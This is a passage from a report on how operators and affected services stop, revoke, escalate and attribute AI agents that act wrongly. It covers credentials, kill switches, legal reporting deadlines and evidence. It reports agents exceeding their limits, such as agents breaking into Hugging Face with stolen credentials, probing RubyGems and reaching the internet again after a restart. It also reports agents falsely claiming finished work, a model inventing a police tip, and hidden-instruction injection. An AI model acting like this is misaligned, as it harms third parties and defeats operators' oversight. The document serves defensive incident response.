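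Cancelling a credential can also cut off people and other agents who use it. The OpenID Foundation group reports that people commonly let agents use their passwords and tokens, and that some insurers' agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. If the travel company's agent uses an employee's login, cancelling it locks the employee out too. The group wants organisations to be able to revoke an agent's identity in real time without affecting the human's account or other agents. This works only if each agent has its own identity from the start.

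Some companies use agents whose credentials they don't control. In Microsoft's identity system, Entra, a company can create agents from another company's template, and the template's publisher manages the credentials. The customer can disable its own copy of an agent but can't manage the publisher's credentials, according to *Entra Agent ID* (2026) by Datadog Security Labs, part of a security company that sells monitoring for such agents. If somebody steals those credentials, every customer may have to disable its agents separately until the publisher replaces the stolen credentials.

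### Sharing a revocation with other services

Suppose the travel company's agents log in to the booking service and the airline through one central login system. If the travel company ends an agent's session there, the booking service and the airline may still keep their own sessions with the agent open. The Shared Signals Framework, which the OpenID Foundation (2025) approved as a final specification, lets companies notify each other as soon as a session ends.

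*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines the messages. "Session revoked" means a session has ended. "Credential change" means someone has created, changed, revoked or deleted a credential. "Risk level change" means the sender has changed its risk rating of a user, device or other subject to low, medium or high. Each message identifies the sender, the recipient and the subject, and can include a reason and the time of the event. After a "session revoked" message from the travel company, the booking service and the airline could each end their own session with the agent.

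A "session revoked" message helps only companies that have agreed to exchange such messages, and the recipient still has to act on it. A small hotel website outside the arrangement, for example, wouldn't receive one. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) doesn't require products to support every use case it lists, so partners should test the message before they rely on it.

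*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), an IETF draft, proposes a way for a security tool or an outside login provider to ask an authorization server to cancel all of a user's tokens at once. The draft requires the server to cancel refresh tokens but again only recommends invalidating access tokens, so the 60-minute gap could remain. It is dated February 2026, expires on 29 August 2026 and is not a standard.

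### Stopping the process, the model account or the machine

The travel company runs the agent's process, so it can stop the agent at every service at once. Stopping the process takes seconds, and most of the delay comes from people. OpenAI began stopping its test runs about five and a half hours after its alert of 19 July 2026, while the UK AI Security Institute ended all of its runs within an hour.

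A stop must not depend on the agent's cooperation. If an employee types "stop" into the agent's chat window, the agent might misread the message or not process it until it has finished a long task. It might also report that it has stopped when it hasn't, just as agents in Shapira and colleagues' experiments sometimes reported finishing work they had not finished. The operator should be able to end the process, cancel the agent's credentials and cut its network connection, all from an account that the agent can't use. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) recommends a separate control interface that has higher privileges than the AI system and keeps working when the system malfunctions.

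A model vendor can suspend the operator's account, which cuts the agent off from that vendor's model, but the agent's software keeps running on the operator's machine. If the agent has already written a script that sends 5,000 changes from a list, the script will send them all without the model. Suspension also cuts off every other agent on the account, so the travel company could lose 39 working agents along with the faulty one. If each agent has its own key, the vendor may be able to disable only the faulty agent's key.

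The hosting company can switch off the machine or disconnect it from the network, which stops the script from sending changes too. Other programs on the machine also lose their connection, possibly including the web page with the travel company's incident contact, so that page should run on a different machine.

### Sub-agents and queued jobs

Suppose the agent has started ten sub-agents, one per hotel, and each makes two wrong changes a minute. The travel company should stop the original agent first, because it may replace any sub-agents the company stops. The company should then use its own records to find and stop the sub-agents, which would otherwise keep sending the booking service 20 wrong changes a minute.

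The booking service may not know that the original agent exists. The OpenID Foundation group describes a request that passes from a person to a personal agent, then to a specialised agent and finally to an agent that contacts an outside service, which may see only that last agent. Cancelling one token may not end every agent's access. RFC 7009 recommends that cancelling a refresh token should also end the access tokens based on the same grant of permission, if the server can cancel access tokens at all, but a sub-agent that obtained its own permission keeps its access.

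*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a legal and technical registry in which a sub-agent's credential derives from that of the agent above it. Cancelling the upper credential would invalidate all those below it, and services in the scheme would refuse them. This would stop the ten sub-agents without the booking service having to find each one. However, the scheme is only a proposal, and the paper lists empirical validation among its open questions. It also couldn't protect a service that doesn't check the credentials.

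Jobs can also wait in a queue. If the booking service sends changes to hotels in batches every 15 minutes, up to 300 wrong changes may be waiting when it blocks the agent. Staff can hold the batch and remove the wrong changes before they reach any hotel, which is much easier than repairing them later. The travel company may have a queue too, because software often retries requests that fail. If nobody clears that queue, hundreds of refused changes could arrive as soon as the booking service lifts its block.

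### Unfinished and completed actions

Stopping an agent in the middle of a task can cause new harm, as with the 50 guests whose old rooms it had cancelled before booking new ones. Saul (2025), who heads a team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers with security incidents, says in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* that killing an agent corrupts the state of systems that depend on it. He adds that customers often improvise their response during an incident, and that such a response can do more damage than the attacker. His presentation doesn't give cases or figures, but the agent might, for example, charge a guest's card at 10:04 and lose its access at 10:05, before it confirms the room.

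If one system handles both the charge and the confirmation, its designers can make sure that either both happen or neither does. A bank and a hotel usually have separate systems, so somebody has to find the unfinished cases and complete or refund each one. The travel company should send the booking service a list of these cases soon after the stop. A person or an ordinary program should finish the work, because the agent that caused the errors may make more.

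When a change has already gone through, the booking service can restore its own record of a double room in seconds, but the hotel may have sold that room to someone else in the meantime. Staff should check with the hotel before they promise the guest anything, starting with the guests who arrive soonest. Some of the 1,300 changes may also be correct, because a few customers did ask the agent to move their trip. Chan and colleagues note in their 2025 paper on infrastructure that a rollback makes it possible to undo an action, but whether to undo it is a separate question. To decide which changes to undo, the booking service needs the travel company's record of what its customers requested.

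### Pausing or killing the process

Killing an agent's process erases anything held only in working memory, such as a list of next steps, partial results or temporary keys. This information could show, for example, whether the agent confused two date formats or followed hidden instructions from a web page. Pausing the process preserves this information so that investigators can copy it.

But a paused process may still have valid credentials, and someone could resume it by mistake. It may also hold a lock on a reservation that prevents staff from correcting it. The travel company can reduce these risks by cancelling the agent's credentials and disconnecting it from the network first. It can then pause the process, copy its memory and kill it. If it can't pause the process quickly and the harm is serious, it should kill the process at once and accept the loss of evidence.

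Killing an agent may destroy little evidence if the operator's software has already written every model output and tool call to a separate log. But Saul finds that many customers don't keep prompt logs or records of an agent's decisions, and they can't create them afterwards. The operator should also protect existing logs from automatic deletion, since investigators will need them to trace the agent's actions.

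The operator faces a similar choice with the agent's identity. In Entra, a company can disable an agent or delete it, according to Datadog Security Labs. Disabling seems the better first step, because the company can still inspect the identity and its permissions.

### What shutdown support should promise

The travel company's promise to "stop the agent on request" should state who can request a stop, what proof the company needs, how much it will stop and who can restart the agent. The rules below are illustrative.

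| What stops | Who may request it | Proof needed | Who authorises a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's changes at one service | That service | Confirmation that the request comes from the service | The service |
| The whole agent | Any affected service, the user, the vendor or the hosting company | Matching entries in the operator's log, or similar reports from two unrelated services | A named manager at the operator |
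| All agents of the same design | The operator's own staff, or an authority with the legal power to order it | Signs of a fault that the agents share, or a valid legal order | The same manager, after a test on a copy of a live service |

The operator's staff should be able to stop any of its agents without meeting these conditions. The conditions are meant to keep out false complaints from strangers, and staff can see the logs for themselves.

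#### Partial and full stops

The Japan AI Safety Institute prefers stopping only the faulty part of a system. In one of its hypothetical scenarios, an agent that plans a company's production reads a report containing hidden instructions and orders an unauthorised shipment. In one version, staff notice only after the goods have left. In the other, a control system blocks the shipment and lets the agent's other work continue. The institute warns that organisations tend to stop too much when they can't tell which part is at fault.

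Blycha and colleagues also suggest narrowing an agent's permissions when a complete stop would cause significant loss. For the booking service, it would be enough to let the agent read reservations but not change them. But a partial stop works only if the operator knows what has gone wrong. If the travel company sees strange changes at three services and can't explain them, it should stop the whole agent and restore its functions one by one.

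#### Who can accept the cost of a stop

Saul recommends that companies prepare a decision tree for each part of an AI system, setting out the options, what each would cost the business and who has the authority to accept that cost. The engineer on duty at 3 a.m. would then already know that she is allowed to give up an hour of sales. But Saul's trees include only the costs to the operator's own business, and leaving the booking agent running costs the travel company almost nothing. The tree should also include outsiders' losses, which an operator could estimate from the number of actions per minute and the time needed to repair each one.

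#### Restarting the agent

Restarting too early can undo the benefit of a stop, as happened when OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests in July 2026 and agents reached the internet again the next day. The person who authorises a restart should therefore not have a deadline that depends on it.

Before restarting the booking agent, the travel company should identify what caused the wrong changes and test the agent on a copy of the booking system to show that it no longer makes them. The company should also issue new credentials, in case an old copy of the agent still has the old ones. Blycha and colleagues point out that OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in isolation, issues new credentials automatically at each restart. The company could then limit the agent to one change a minute for the first few hours, so that a remaining fault would cause at most 60 wrong changes an hour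 instead of 1,200.

#### Recording when the agent's authority ended

The operator should record both when it withdrew the agent's authority and when the agent actually stopped, because the two times can differ. Blycha and colleagues explain that, at common law, a company that has presented an agent as authorised can remain bound to someone who deals with the agent in good faith and doesn't know that its authority has ended. They cite an 1879 English case about a human agent. If a court applied the same rule to software, a hotel that accepted a group booking from a travel company's agent at 10:10 might be able to hold the company to it, even though the company had withdrawn the agent's authority at 10:05.

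### Wrongful stops and continued harm

The travel company will sometimes have to decide whether to stop the agent before it knows whether a report is correct, and a rough calculation can help. At the repair cost used earlier, the booking service loses €30 for every minute the agent keeps acting.

Suppose pausing the agent at this one service costs the travel company €10 a minute in lost business if the report is wrong. If *p* is the probability that the report is right, pausing is better when 30*p* is greater than 10(1 − *p*), which means whenever *p* is above 25%, even if the company thinks the report is probably wrong. If the company could stop the harm only by shutting down all 40 agents, at a cost of €270 a minute, it would need to be more than 90% sure. A precise way to stop one agent therefore lets an operator act on much weaker evidence.

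If the travel company spends five minutes reading its logs before it pauses the agent, and the report is right, the booking service loses €150. If the company pauses the agent first and the report is wrong, the company loses €50. The company should therefore pause the agent first and check afterwards, unless it has a strong reason to doubt the report.

The calculation gives the same weight to a euro lost by either company. An operator in the middle of an incident may give more weight to its own lost business than to the other company's repair work. The calculation also leaves out harm that money can't repair. An operator should stop an agent that cancels hospital appointments before anyone has estimated the costs, unless stopping it would put patients in danger. In that case, the hospital needs a person or a simpler program ready to take over the agent's work.

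## Escalating a report and notifying those affected

Suppose the booking service has blocked the agent's account, but nobody at the travel company has answered the report sent at 09:50. The agent can no longer change reservations there, but it may still be working elsewhere, and the travel company may soon delete the logs that would show which changes its customers asked for. The booking service's staff have to decide whom to contact next. Whoever reads the report at the travel company will face a similar decision, because the agent may have harmed other services that haven't noticed.

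### Whom a service should contact next

| Contact | What it can do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Model vendor | Find the operator's account, forward the report and suspend the account | It has to find the right session first, and the operator may switch to another vendor |
| Hosting company or platform | Disconnect a machine, close an account, remove material the agent left and keep records | It controls only its own systems |
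| National cyber response team | Give advice, contact its counterparts abroad and warn other possible victims | It usually can't order a private company to stop an agent |
| Police | Investigate a suspected crime and use legal powers to obtain names and records | Investigations are slow, and a malfunction may not be a crime |
| Regulator | Investigate an operator, order changes and impose fines | It covers only its own field and may take months |

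The contacts near the top are more likely to stop the agent today, while those near the bottom have more power to investigate. A service should start at the top but shouldn't wait for each contact to fail before trying the next. If the block on the agent didn't hold, every half-hour of waiting would mean another 600 wrong changes. The booking service could give the travel company ten minutes to respond, then write to both the vendor and the hosting company at 10:00. It should use one case number and tell each company who else it has contacted so they can coordinate.

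If the service doesn't know which vendor is involved, as Hugging Face didn't in July 2026, it may have to start with the hosting company.

Each message should separately ask the recipient to stop the agent, forward the report to the recipient's customer and preserve the recipient's records. A hosting company may refuse to disconnect a customer on a stranger's word, but it can keep a copy of its logs without deciding who is right. Preserving records is urgent because many organisations delete logs after 90 days, according to the Mitiga co-founder's article in TechRadar. He cites a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the police in Philadelphia, which went undetected for 72 days. With 90-day retention, the police would have had 18 days left to save their logs. Australia's Medicare agency, which heard after 84 days, would have had six. Google took roughly four months to confirm that its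 Gemini model had breached three companies in May, and logs kept for 90 days would have been deleted about a month before then.

A national cyber response team can help a service that has no other companies left to contact. In the United States, this is mainly the job of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). In the EU, the NIS2 cybersecurity directive requires every member state to have at least one such team. If an organisation covered by the directive sends an early warning, the team or authority should answer within 24 hours where possible, and give advice on request. Other organisations can report significant incidents voluntarily, but the team may deal with compulsory reports first.

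The police can obtain information that a vendor or hosting company won't give to a stranger. They may also act faster in future. The FBI's new Cyber Strategy aims to cut the time between detecting a threat and notifying partners from days to hours, and from hours to minutes, according to FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* This target applies to warnings the FBI sends, not to its answers to complaints.

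The TechRadar article advises victims to report an agent's actions as an intrusion. That advice fits the Hugging Face case, where agents broke in. The agent at the booking service may have used a valid account for its intended purpose, so the service should be careful not to claim a break-in when it reports the incorrect changes.

Regulators also accept some reports from outsiders, though these are unlikely to get a faulty agent stopped within hours. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to give the public a way to report a "critical safety incident". Under Article 85 of the EU AI Act, any person or company with grounds to think that someone has broken the act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules.

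#### When to skip a step

If an agent is cancelling hospital appointments or interfering with medical equipment, the hospital should first protect its patients and call the emergency services if it needs them. Someone else can contact the operator at the same time.

A service that suspects deliberate abuse should avoid warning the operator. It can report directly to the police, the vendor and the hosting company, and ask the two companies not to forward the report until the police have replied. The suspicion may be wrong, because even an agent that uses stolen credentials, as the agents at Hugging Face did, may have an operator who intended no harm.

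When the vendor is also the operator, forwarding the report achieves nothing. The service should write to the company's security team and, if it gets no reply, go to the national response team. The service can skip most of the list when the harm is small. For example, if an agent made ten wrong changes and staff have reversed them all, one report to the operator is probably enough.

The service's own legal deadlines apply whether or not the operator answers. If the incident involves guests' personal data, the service may have to notify a data protection authority before it knows whose agent was responsible.

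### Whom an operator should tell, and in what order

An operator should first tell the people who can still prevent harm. For the travel company, a sensible order would be:

1. services where the agent may still be acting, and the owners of any credentials it has used, because they can block it and cancel those credentials
2. platforms, hosting companies and package registries that hold anything the agent left behind
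3. authorities to which the law requires a report
4. other services the agent affected, and customers whose requests it mishandled
5. the public

One employee can prepare the report to the authorities while another telephones the services, so the third step needn't wait for the second. The operator may also have to go public early if it can't work out whom the agent affected. However, if the agent has found a flaw in widely used software, the software's maintainers need time to fix the flaw before it becomes public.

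Operators easily overlook organisations whose systems the agent used on the way to its target. During the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's agents stored files with a third company and used exposed credentials for accounts on four other services. The owners of those accounts needed to know, even though Hugging Face was the target.

#### What the notice must contain

FedScoop describes an exercise in which a security team detects an intruder but notifies a federal partner without including the technical evidence the partner needs to act. An operator could make the same mistake by writing only that "one of our agents may have interacted with your systems", because the recipient wouldn't know which records to search.

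The travel company could instead write, "Between 09:00 and 10:05 UTC on 3 March, our agent made 1,300 changes through your account TC-118. We attach the reservation numbers. We can find no matching customer request for 1,260 of the changes. We stopped the agent at 10:05 and have found no copies of it. Please hold any changes still waiting to go to hotels."

The booking service could act on this message at once. In a more serious case, the notice should also list:

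- what the agent read or copied, including any personal data
- every credential it used or saw, described without printing the secret itself
- anything it left behind, such as new accounts, published packages or notes for other agents
- what the operator doesn't know yet
- a person to call, and the time of the next update

The notice also has to seem genuine, because a message from an unknown company urging staff to change their passwords looks like a scam. The operator should leave out login links and invite the recipient to call a number published on the operator's website. Services can help by publishing a security contact, so that the operator doesn't spend a day looking for the right person.

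A notice can be worth sending before the operator is certain of the problem, though operators may want to wait. Suppose the travel company thinks there is a 20% chance that its agent copied an airline's access token. Checking would take the airline two hours, and dealing with misuse of the token would take it 100 hours. The expected loss is 20 hours, so the airline would want to know. If the check could prevent the whole loss, a notice would be worthwhile at any probability above 2%. The notice should state how likely the operator thinks the problem is, so that the airline can decide which of its warnings to check first.

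### The key practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices that give laboratories similar advice. The practices focus on agents that work on long tasks with little human supervision. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, CISA was thinking especially of unreleased systems with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's tests before the Hugging Face intrusion closely fit that description.

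| Stage | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Staff readiness | Limit network access to an approved list, and set up channels for reports from outside |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring; 4. Testing the monitors | Keep agents away from the logs, and attack the monitors to find weaknesses |
| Respond | 5. Evidence; 6. Shutdown | Keep the tool calls that the system refused, and pause similar agents |
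| Recover | 7. Checks before a restart | Replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it |
| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public | Share timelines and transcripts with the affected parties' own responders |

The practices centre on the "SI control incident", in which an agent exceeds its operator's limits without being told to. According to National Law Review, the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas an ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information. One event can be both, for example when a laboratory's agent breaks into another company. A control incident can also happen without hacking, such as when an agent makes a payment or contacts an outsider without authority. The agencies also define a "near-miss" as an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't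 become one.

Practice 6.4, as quoted in the TechRadar article, calls on a laboratory to revoke credentials "under the organization's control". This limit is sensible, since a laboratory can't cancel a token that another company issued, but it can leave dangerous access in place. If an agent has found someone else's password on a public website, the laboratory can delete its copy, but the password will keep working until the owner changes it.

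Practice 8.1 can close this gap because it calls for notifying the affected parties. According to National Law Review's summary, these include third parties whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, even if they weren't its final target. A laboratory that follows both practices would cancel its own credentials and tell other owners which of theirs to cancel. But the practices are voluntary, so a service that isn't notified has no claim under them.

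Once laboratories have made any reports the law requires, the agencies also ask them for voluntary reports detailing control incidents and near-misses. These should explain what the agent did without permission and why, as well as which system it compromised. The last practice is to share details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

#### Does the document neglect victims?

The Mitiga co-founder counts about 30 incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026, and thinks the total is probably above 80. About half reached an outside party, and by his account none of the victims he names was training or evaluating an agent at the time. He objects that the definition of a control incident leaves out agents that an attacker has hijacked. He also objects that the recommended monitoring covers the model, the software around it, the host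 machine and the network, but not the accounts and access tokens that an agent uses to act on other companies' systems.

His company sells security services to the kind of organisation he describes, and he doesn't publish the list behind his figure of 80. The objection about hijacked agents is still a good one, because a harmed service needs the same notice whether or not an attacker hijacked the agent. The objection about tokens is weaker, because the document refers to a separate CISA and NIST report on protecting identity tokens, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, and practice 6 deals with revoking credentials.

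He is also right that the document gives victims little guidance on what to do. It explains how a laboratory should notify a service, but not how the service should search its logs or whom it should call. His own list fills some of this gap by advising companies to look for new apps, packages and automatic connections that an agent may have created, and to put notification terms in their contracts with agent vendors.

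NIST's plans partly answer the criticism, although NIST didn't present them as a reply. It plans to update SP 800-61, its main guide to handling cybersecurity incidents. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is considering a second part for the update, on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions that cause harm. Advice to a harmed service would fit naturally in that part.

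### OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organisations

By 26 September 2026, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of what it calls "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). It announced this in a blog post around 1 October. The notices came from a review of its models' activities that began after the Hugging Face intrusion. CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that OpenAI was searching roughly 50 petabytes of data (50 million gigabytes) and expected the work to take months.

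The figure of 100 counts recipients, so it doesn't show the number or severity of the break-ins. OpenAI said that Hugging Face remained the most severe case it had found. It described some of the others as models using internet access "in unintended ways" or without the restrictions that, in retrospect, would have been ideal. That description could cover anything from reading a public page too often to using somebody's password, so a recipient should ask for the times, accounts and actions involved in its own case.

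Notifying so many organisations is much better than leaving each to discover the problem itself, as RubyGems apparently had to. But 26 September was 68 days after OpenAI learned of its role at Hugging Face, and some of the activity was older. Because the review was unfinished, an organisation that had heard nothing by then couldn't conclude that OpenAI's agents had left it alone. If it found suspicious log entries, it could send OpenAI the exact times and any unusual text. OpenAI could search 50 petabytes for those details much more easily than for an unknown event.

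### Hotlines for reports by agents

Agents sometimes find evidence of misbehaviour that neither a vendor nor a service is watching. For example, in the UK AI Security Institute's test, the agents that found another agent's instructions on GitHub could have reported them. Two new hotlines let agents report suspected misbehaviour by other agents, according to Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026).

A report of this kind is a lead for a person to check. The false tip to the Philadelphia police shows that a model can invent an accusation. Someone could also plant a web page that persuades visiting agents to report a rival's agent. A thousand agents might read that page and send a thousand reports, but reports from agents that run on the same model and read the same text are not independent evidence.

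An agent might also send its operator's confidential files to the hotline as evidence. Under the October practices, contacting an outsider without authority can itself be a control incident, so an agent that reports an incident to the hotline without permission could cause a second one. Operators should decide in advance whether their agents may use a hotline and what the agents may send. It is probably safest for the agent to alert its own operator first, with the hotline as a second route if the operator has approved it.

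### Deadlines set by law

Several laws require reports of AI or cybersecurity incidents. The table also includes the general-purpose AI code of practice, which is voluntary, because companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with Article 55 of the AI Act.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Trigger | How soon | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | A serious incident | Without undue delay | 2 August 2025; the Commission can enforce it from 2 August 2026 |
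| EU code of practice | Providers of such models that have signed | The same bodies | A serious incident involving the model | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Published July 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | The market surveillance authority where the incident happened | A serious incident linked to the system | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
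| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The Office of Emergency Services | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | A critical safety incident | 72 hours after determining that one occurred | 1 January 2027 |
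| GDPR, Articles 33 and 34 | The organisation that controls the personal data | The data protection authority, and the people concerned if the risk to them is high | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk | 72 hours where feasible for the authority; without undue delay for individuals | 25 May 2018 |
| NIS2, Article 23 | Organisations in listed sectors, mostly medium-sized or larger | The national response team or authority | A significant incident affecting their services | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report a month later | 18 October 2024, through national laws that some countries passed late |

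The EU's amending law of July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, so older summaries that say Article 73 applies from August 2026 are out of date. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR's reporting deadline from 72 hours to 96 and requiring reports to authorities only for high-risk breaches. The Vanguard USA mentions a US Senate bill that would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

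Most incidents in this report would fall below the AI laws' thresholds. A "serious incident" in the EU AI Act involves death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's list covers deaths and injuries from a loss of control or stolen model weights, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Wrong hotel bookings don't meet either definition. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face might come under the five-day limit in the EU code, but would be harder to fit California's list.

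Most deadlines also start late, because they run from when an organisation discovers an incident or becomes aware of it. An operator with poor monitoring can therefore take months to notice an incident and still report it on time. OpenAI told Hugging Face of its role on the day the two companies connected their investigations, so better monitoring would have made more difference than a 72-hour limit counted from that day.

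#### Does the harmed service have a right to be told?

The AI Act's incident rules, SB 53 and the RAISE Act direct reports to authorities, and none of them requires a developer to notify a service harmed by its agent. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation at its May workshop, also separates the two tasks. It defines incident reporting as a one-way notification, typically from industry to an authority, and puts affected parties under incident response. It also warns against assuming that a duty to report can replace the ability to respond. An authority may pass a report on to the booking service, but the service can't rely on that.

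The GDPR comes closer, because it requires a company that processes personal data on another organisation's behalf to tell that organisation about a breach without undue delay. An operator hired by the booking service to handle its guests' data would have to notify it. But the travel company works for travellers, so the rule wouldn't normally apply to it. The GDPR also requires notice to individuals whom a breach puts at high risk, which protects the guests but not the booking service as a company.

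Under NIS2, a covered organisation must, where appropriate, tell the recipients of its services about a significant incident that is likely to affect those services. If the booking service's cloud provider suffered such an incident, the provider might have to warn the booking service. But the travel company doesn't supply anything to the booking service, so this rule doesn't require the travel company to warn it either.

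The booking service may also have to report the incident. Unauthorised changes to guests' reservations could count as a personal data breach, because the GDPR's definition includes the alteration of personal data through a breach of security. If staff notice the changes on a Friday morning, the 72-hour reporting deadline falls on Monday morning. The travel company, whose agent made the changes, might have no legal duty to report anything, but its silence could still count against it in a later claim for damages.

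A service that wants a right to be notified therefore has to create one by contract. The booking service could require anyone who runs an agent on its site to notify it within 24 hours of learning that the agent had acted wrongly there, and to keep the relevant logs for a year. The contract should require notice of any action the customer didn't request or the service didn't permit, so that the operator can't avoid giving notice by arguing over whether an attacker had hijacked the agent.

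## Finding the operator after an incident

Suppose the travel company's agent sent no signature, and its access token leads to an account opened under an invented name. The booking service then knows everything the agent did on its site but not whom to bill for the repairs. The service's records may still lead to a name, usually through a hosting company, a payment company or an account holder. The model vendor may also be able to find the agent's session in its logs, if the service can give it something to search for.

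### What each piece of evidence proves

| Evidence | What it can establish | Whom to ask next | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request log | What the agent did on this service, and when | Staff can use its times in every other inquiry | The clock may be wrong, or entries may be missing |
| Account and access token | Which account made the requests | The account holder | Someone may have stolen the account |
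| Payment record | Which card or bank account paid | The payment company | The card may be stolen, or a whole department may share it |
| IP address | Which network the requests came through | The hosting company or internet provider | The machine may belong to another victim |
| Valid signature | Which key signed the request | The owner of the website that published the key | A thief may hold the key |
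| Files left behind | What the agent wrote, and sometimes when and why | The platform that stores them | Anyone can type a company's name into a file |
| The agent's own statements | What it claimed about itself | Whoever it named, as a possible witness | The agent may have invented them |

#### IP addresses

The address a request came from can lead to somebody who has nothing to do with the agent. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the agents in the July 2026 intrusion took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running without a login, and sent requests to other companies through it. A company that traced those requests would have reached Modal and then its customer, who was another victim. The agents also used stolen credentials to connect the application to Hugging Face's private network, so an investigator there could have mistaken some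 of the traffic for a colleague's.

The owner of the machine can still provide valuable evidence. Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed the agents' actions by matching the company's logs with logs that the agents had left on an outside machine they were using as a base, according to the investigators' account in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The first message to the owner of a suspicious address should therefore ask for help and copies of the logs, without making an accusation.

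#### Accounts and payments

Stolen accounts mislead investigators in the same way, because the names on them belong to people who have lost control of them. An independent researcher found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face users' accounts by 13 May 2026 and used them to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. The researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the agents were looking for a way in but saw no sign that the agents had found one.

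Before the booking service blames an account holder, its staff can check whether the account's behavior changed suddenly. Suppose a hotel manager has logged in from Lisbon on weekday mornings for three years, and her account then starts making 20 changes a minute from a rented server. Probably either someone else has her password or she has started using an agent, and staff can ask her which.

Payment records are useful because it's harder to open a bank account under a false name than an e-mail account. If the agent's account paid a deposit, the booking service may already have a billing name. The payment company can usually connect a card to its holder, but will normally disclose the name only to the police or under a court order. The holder may not be the person who ran the agent, since one employee's company card may pay for software that forty colleagues use.

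#### Files and statements the agent left

Investigators can learn a lot from an agent's files, such as the packages uploaded to RubyGems. Kitts and colleagues list one named "chatoaitestgit1778552630". If the number is a Unix timestamp, which counts the seconds since the start of 1970, it means 02:23:50 UTC on 12 May 2026, in the middle of the flood. Four more packages have similar names, each referring to a different system for managing code, and their numbers fall within the next 33 seconds. One agent was probably working through a list of methods. Operators can search their logs much faster with a time accurate to the second than with only a report of a flood in May. Investigators can check the number against the registry's own upload times, since an agent can put any number in a name.

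Infosecurity Magazine reports that 1,397 of the packages mentioned r.jina.ai, a web-reading service that OpenAI's agents had used heavily on the German wiki. This supports the link to OpenAI, but similar behaviour is weaker evidence of who ran an agent when its model is on sale to the public, because thousands of operators may use the same model and their agents may all favour the same tools. The booking service could correctly recognise the model and still not know which of the vendor's customers ran the agent.

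Sometimes the files aren't enough to tell whether an agent was involved. RubyGems had every package, but after the researchers published, it wrote that it could not determine whether AI agents had created them, according to The Standard's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*. It also found no evidence that the attempts to steal users' keys had succeeded. OpenAI could confirm its role because it had records that RubyGems lacked.

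An agent's statements about itself deserve the least trust, even when they are detailed. In Arbel and colleagues' story about the home internet connection, the agent that approved the connection called itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)", a name nobody recognised. An agent can invent an official-looking build number as easily as a name. The TechRadar article advises companies to treat an agent's account of itself as a claim and to rely on the receiving system's own logs.

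#### Independent evidence

Several clues can come from a single source, and together they are then hardly stronger than any one of them. If a thief takes over the hotel manager's account, for example, the account name, the access token and the saved card will all lead to the manager. The booking service should look for evidence that the thief could not have supplied, such as the hosting company's record of who rented the server.

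The link between Hugging Face and OpenAI was convincing because the two companies had found the same credentials in separate investigations, and because an impostor would have had trouble guessing the name of the OpenAI server in Hugging Face's evidence.

### What to preserve

OpenAI discovered its link to Hugging Face through files it had saved while removing them from public view. If its staff had only deleted the files, they might not have known to call Hugging Face that day. People who clean up after an agent should copy whatever it left before removing it.

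The booking service should save:

- complete requests and replies, including headers, for the whole incident and at least a day before it
- each source address with its port number and exact time, because an internet provider that shares one address among many customers may need all three to find the right one
- the account's sign-up details, login history, password changes and tokens, described without the working secrets
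- payment references and billing names
- any signatures, together with the public key that verified them, because the owner may replace the key
- files, messages and accounts the agent created, with their upload times
- the affected reservations before and after each change
- a list of what the service's own staff did, so that nobody later mistakes a repair for one of the agent's changes
- every report sent and every reply received

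The copies should be stored where neither the agent nor anyone using an ordinary employee login can alter them. Staff can record a cryptographic hash of each file on the day they save it, so the service can later show that nobody has edited the file since. They should also note who made the copy and how far off the server's clock was.

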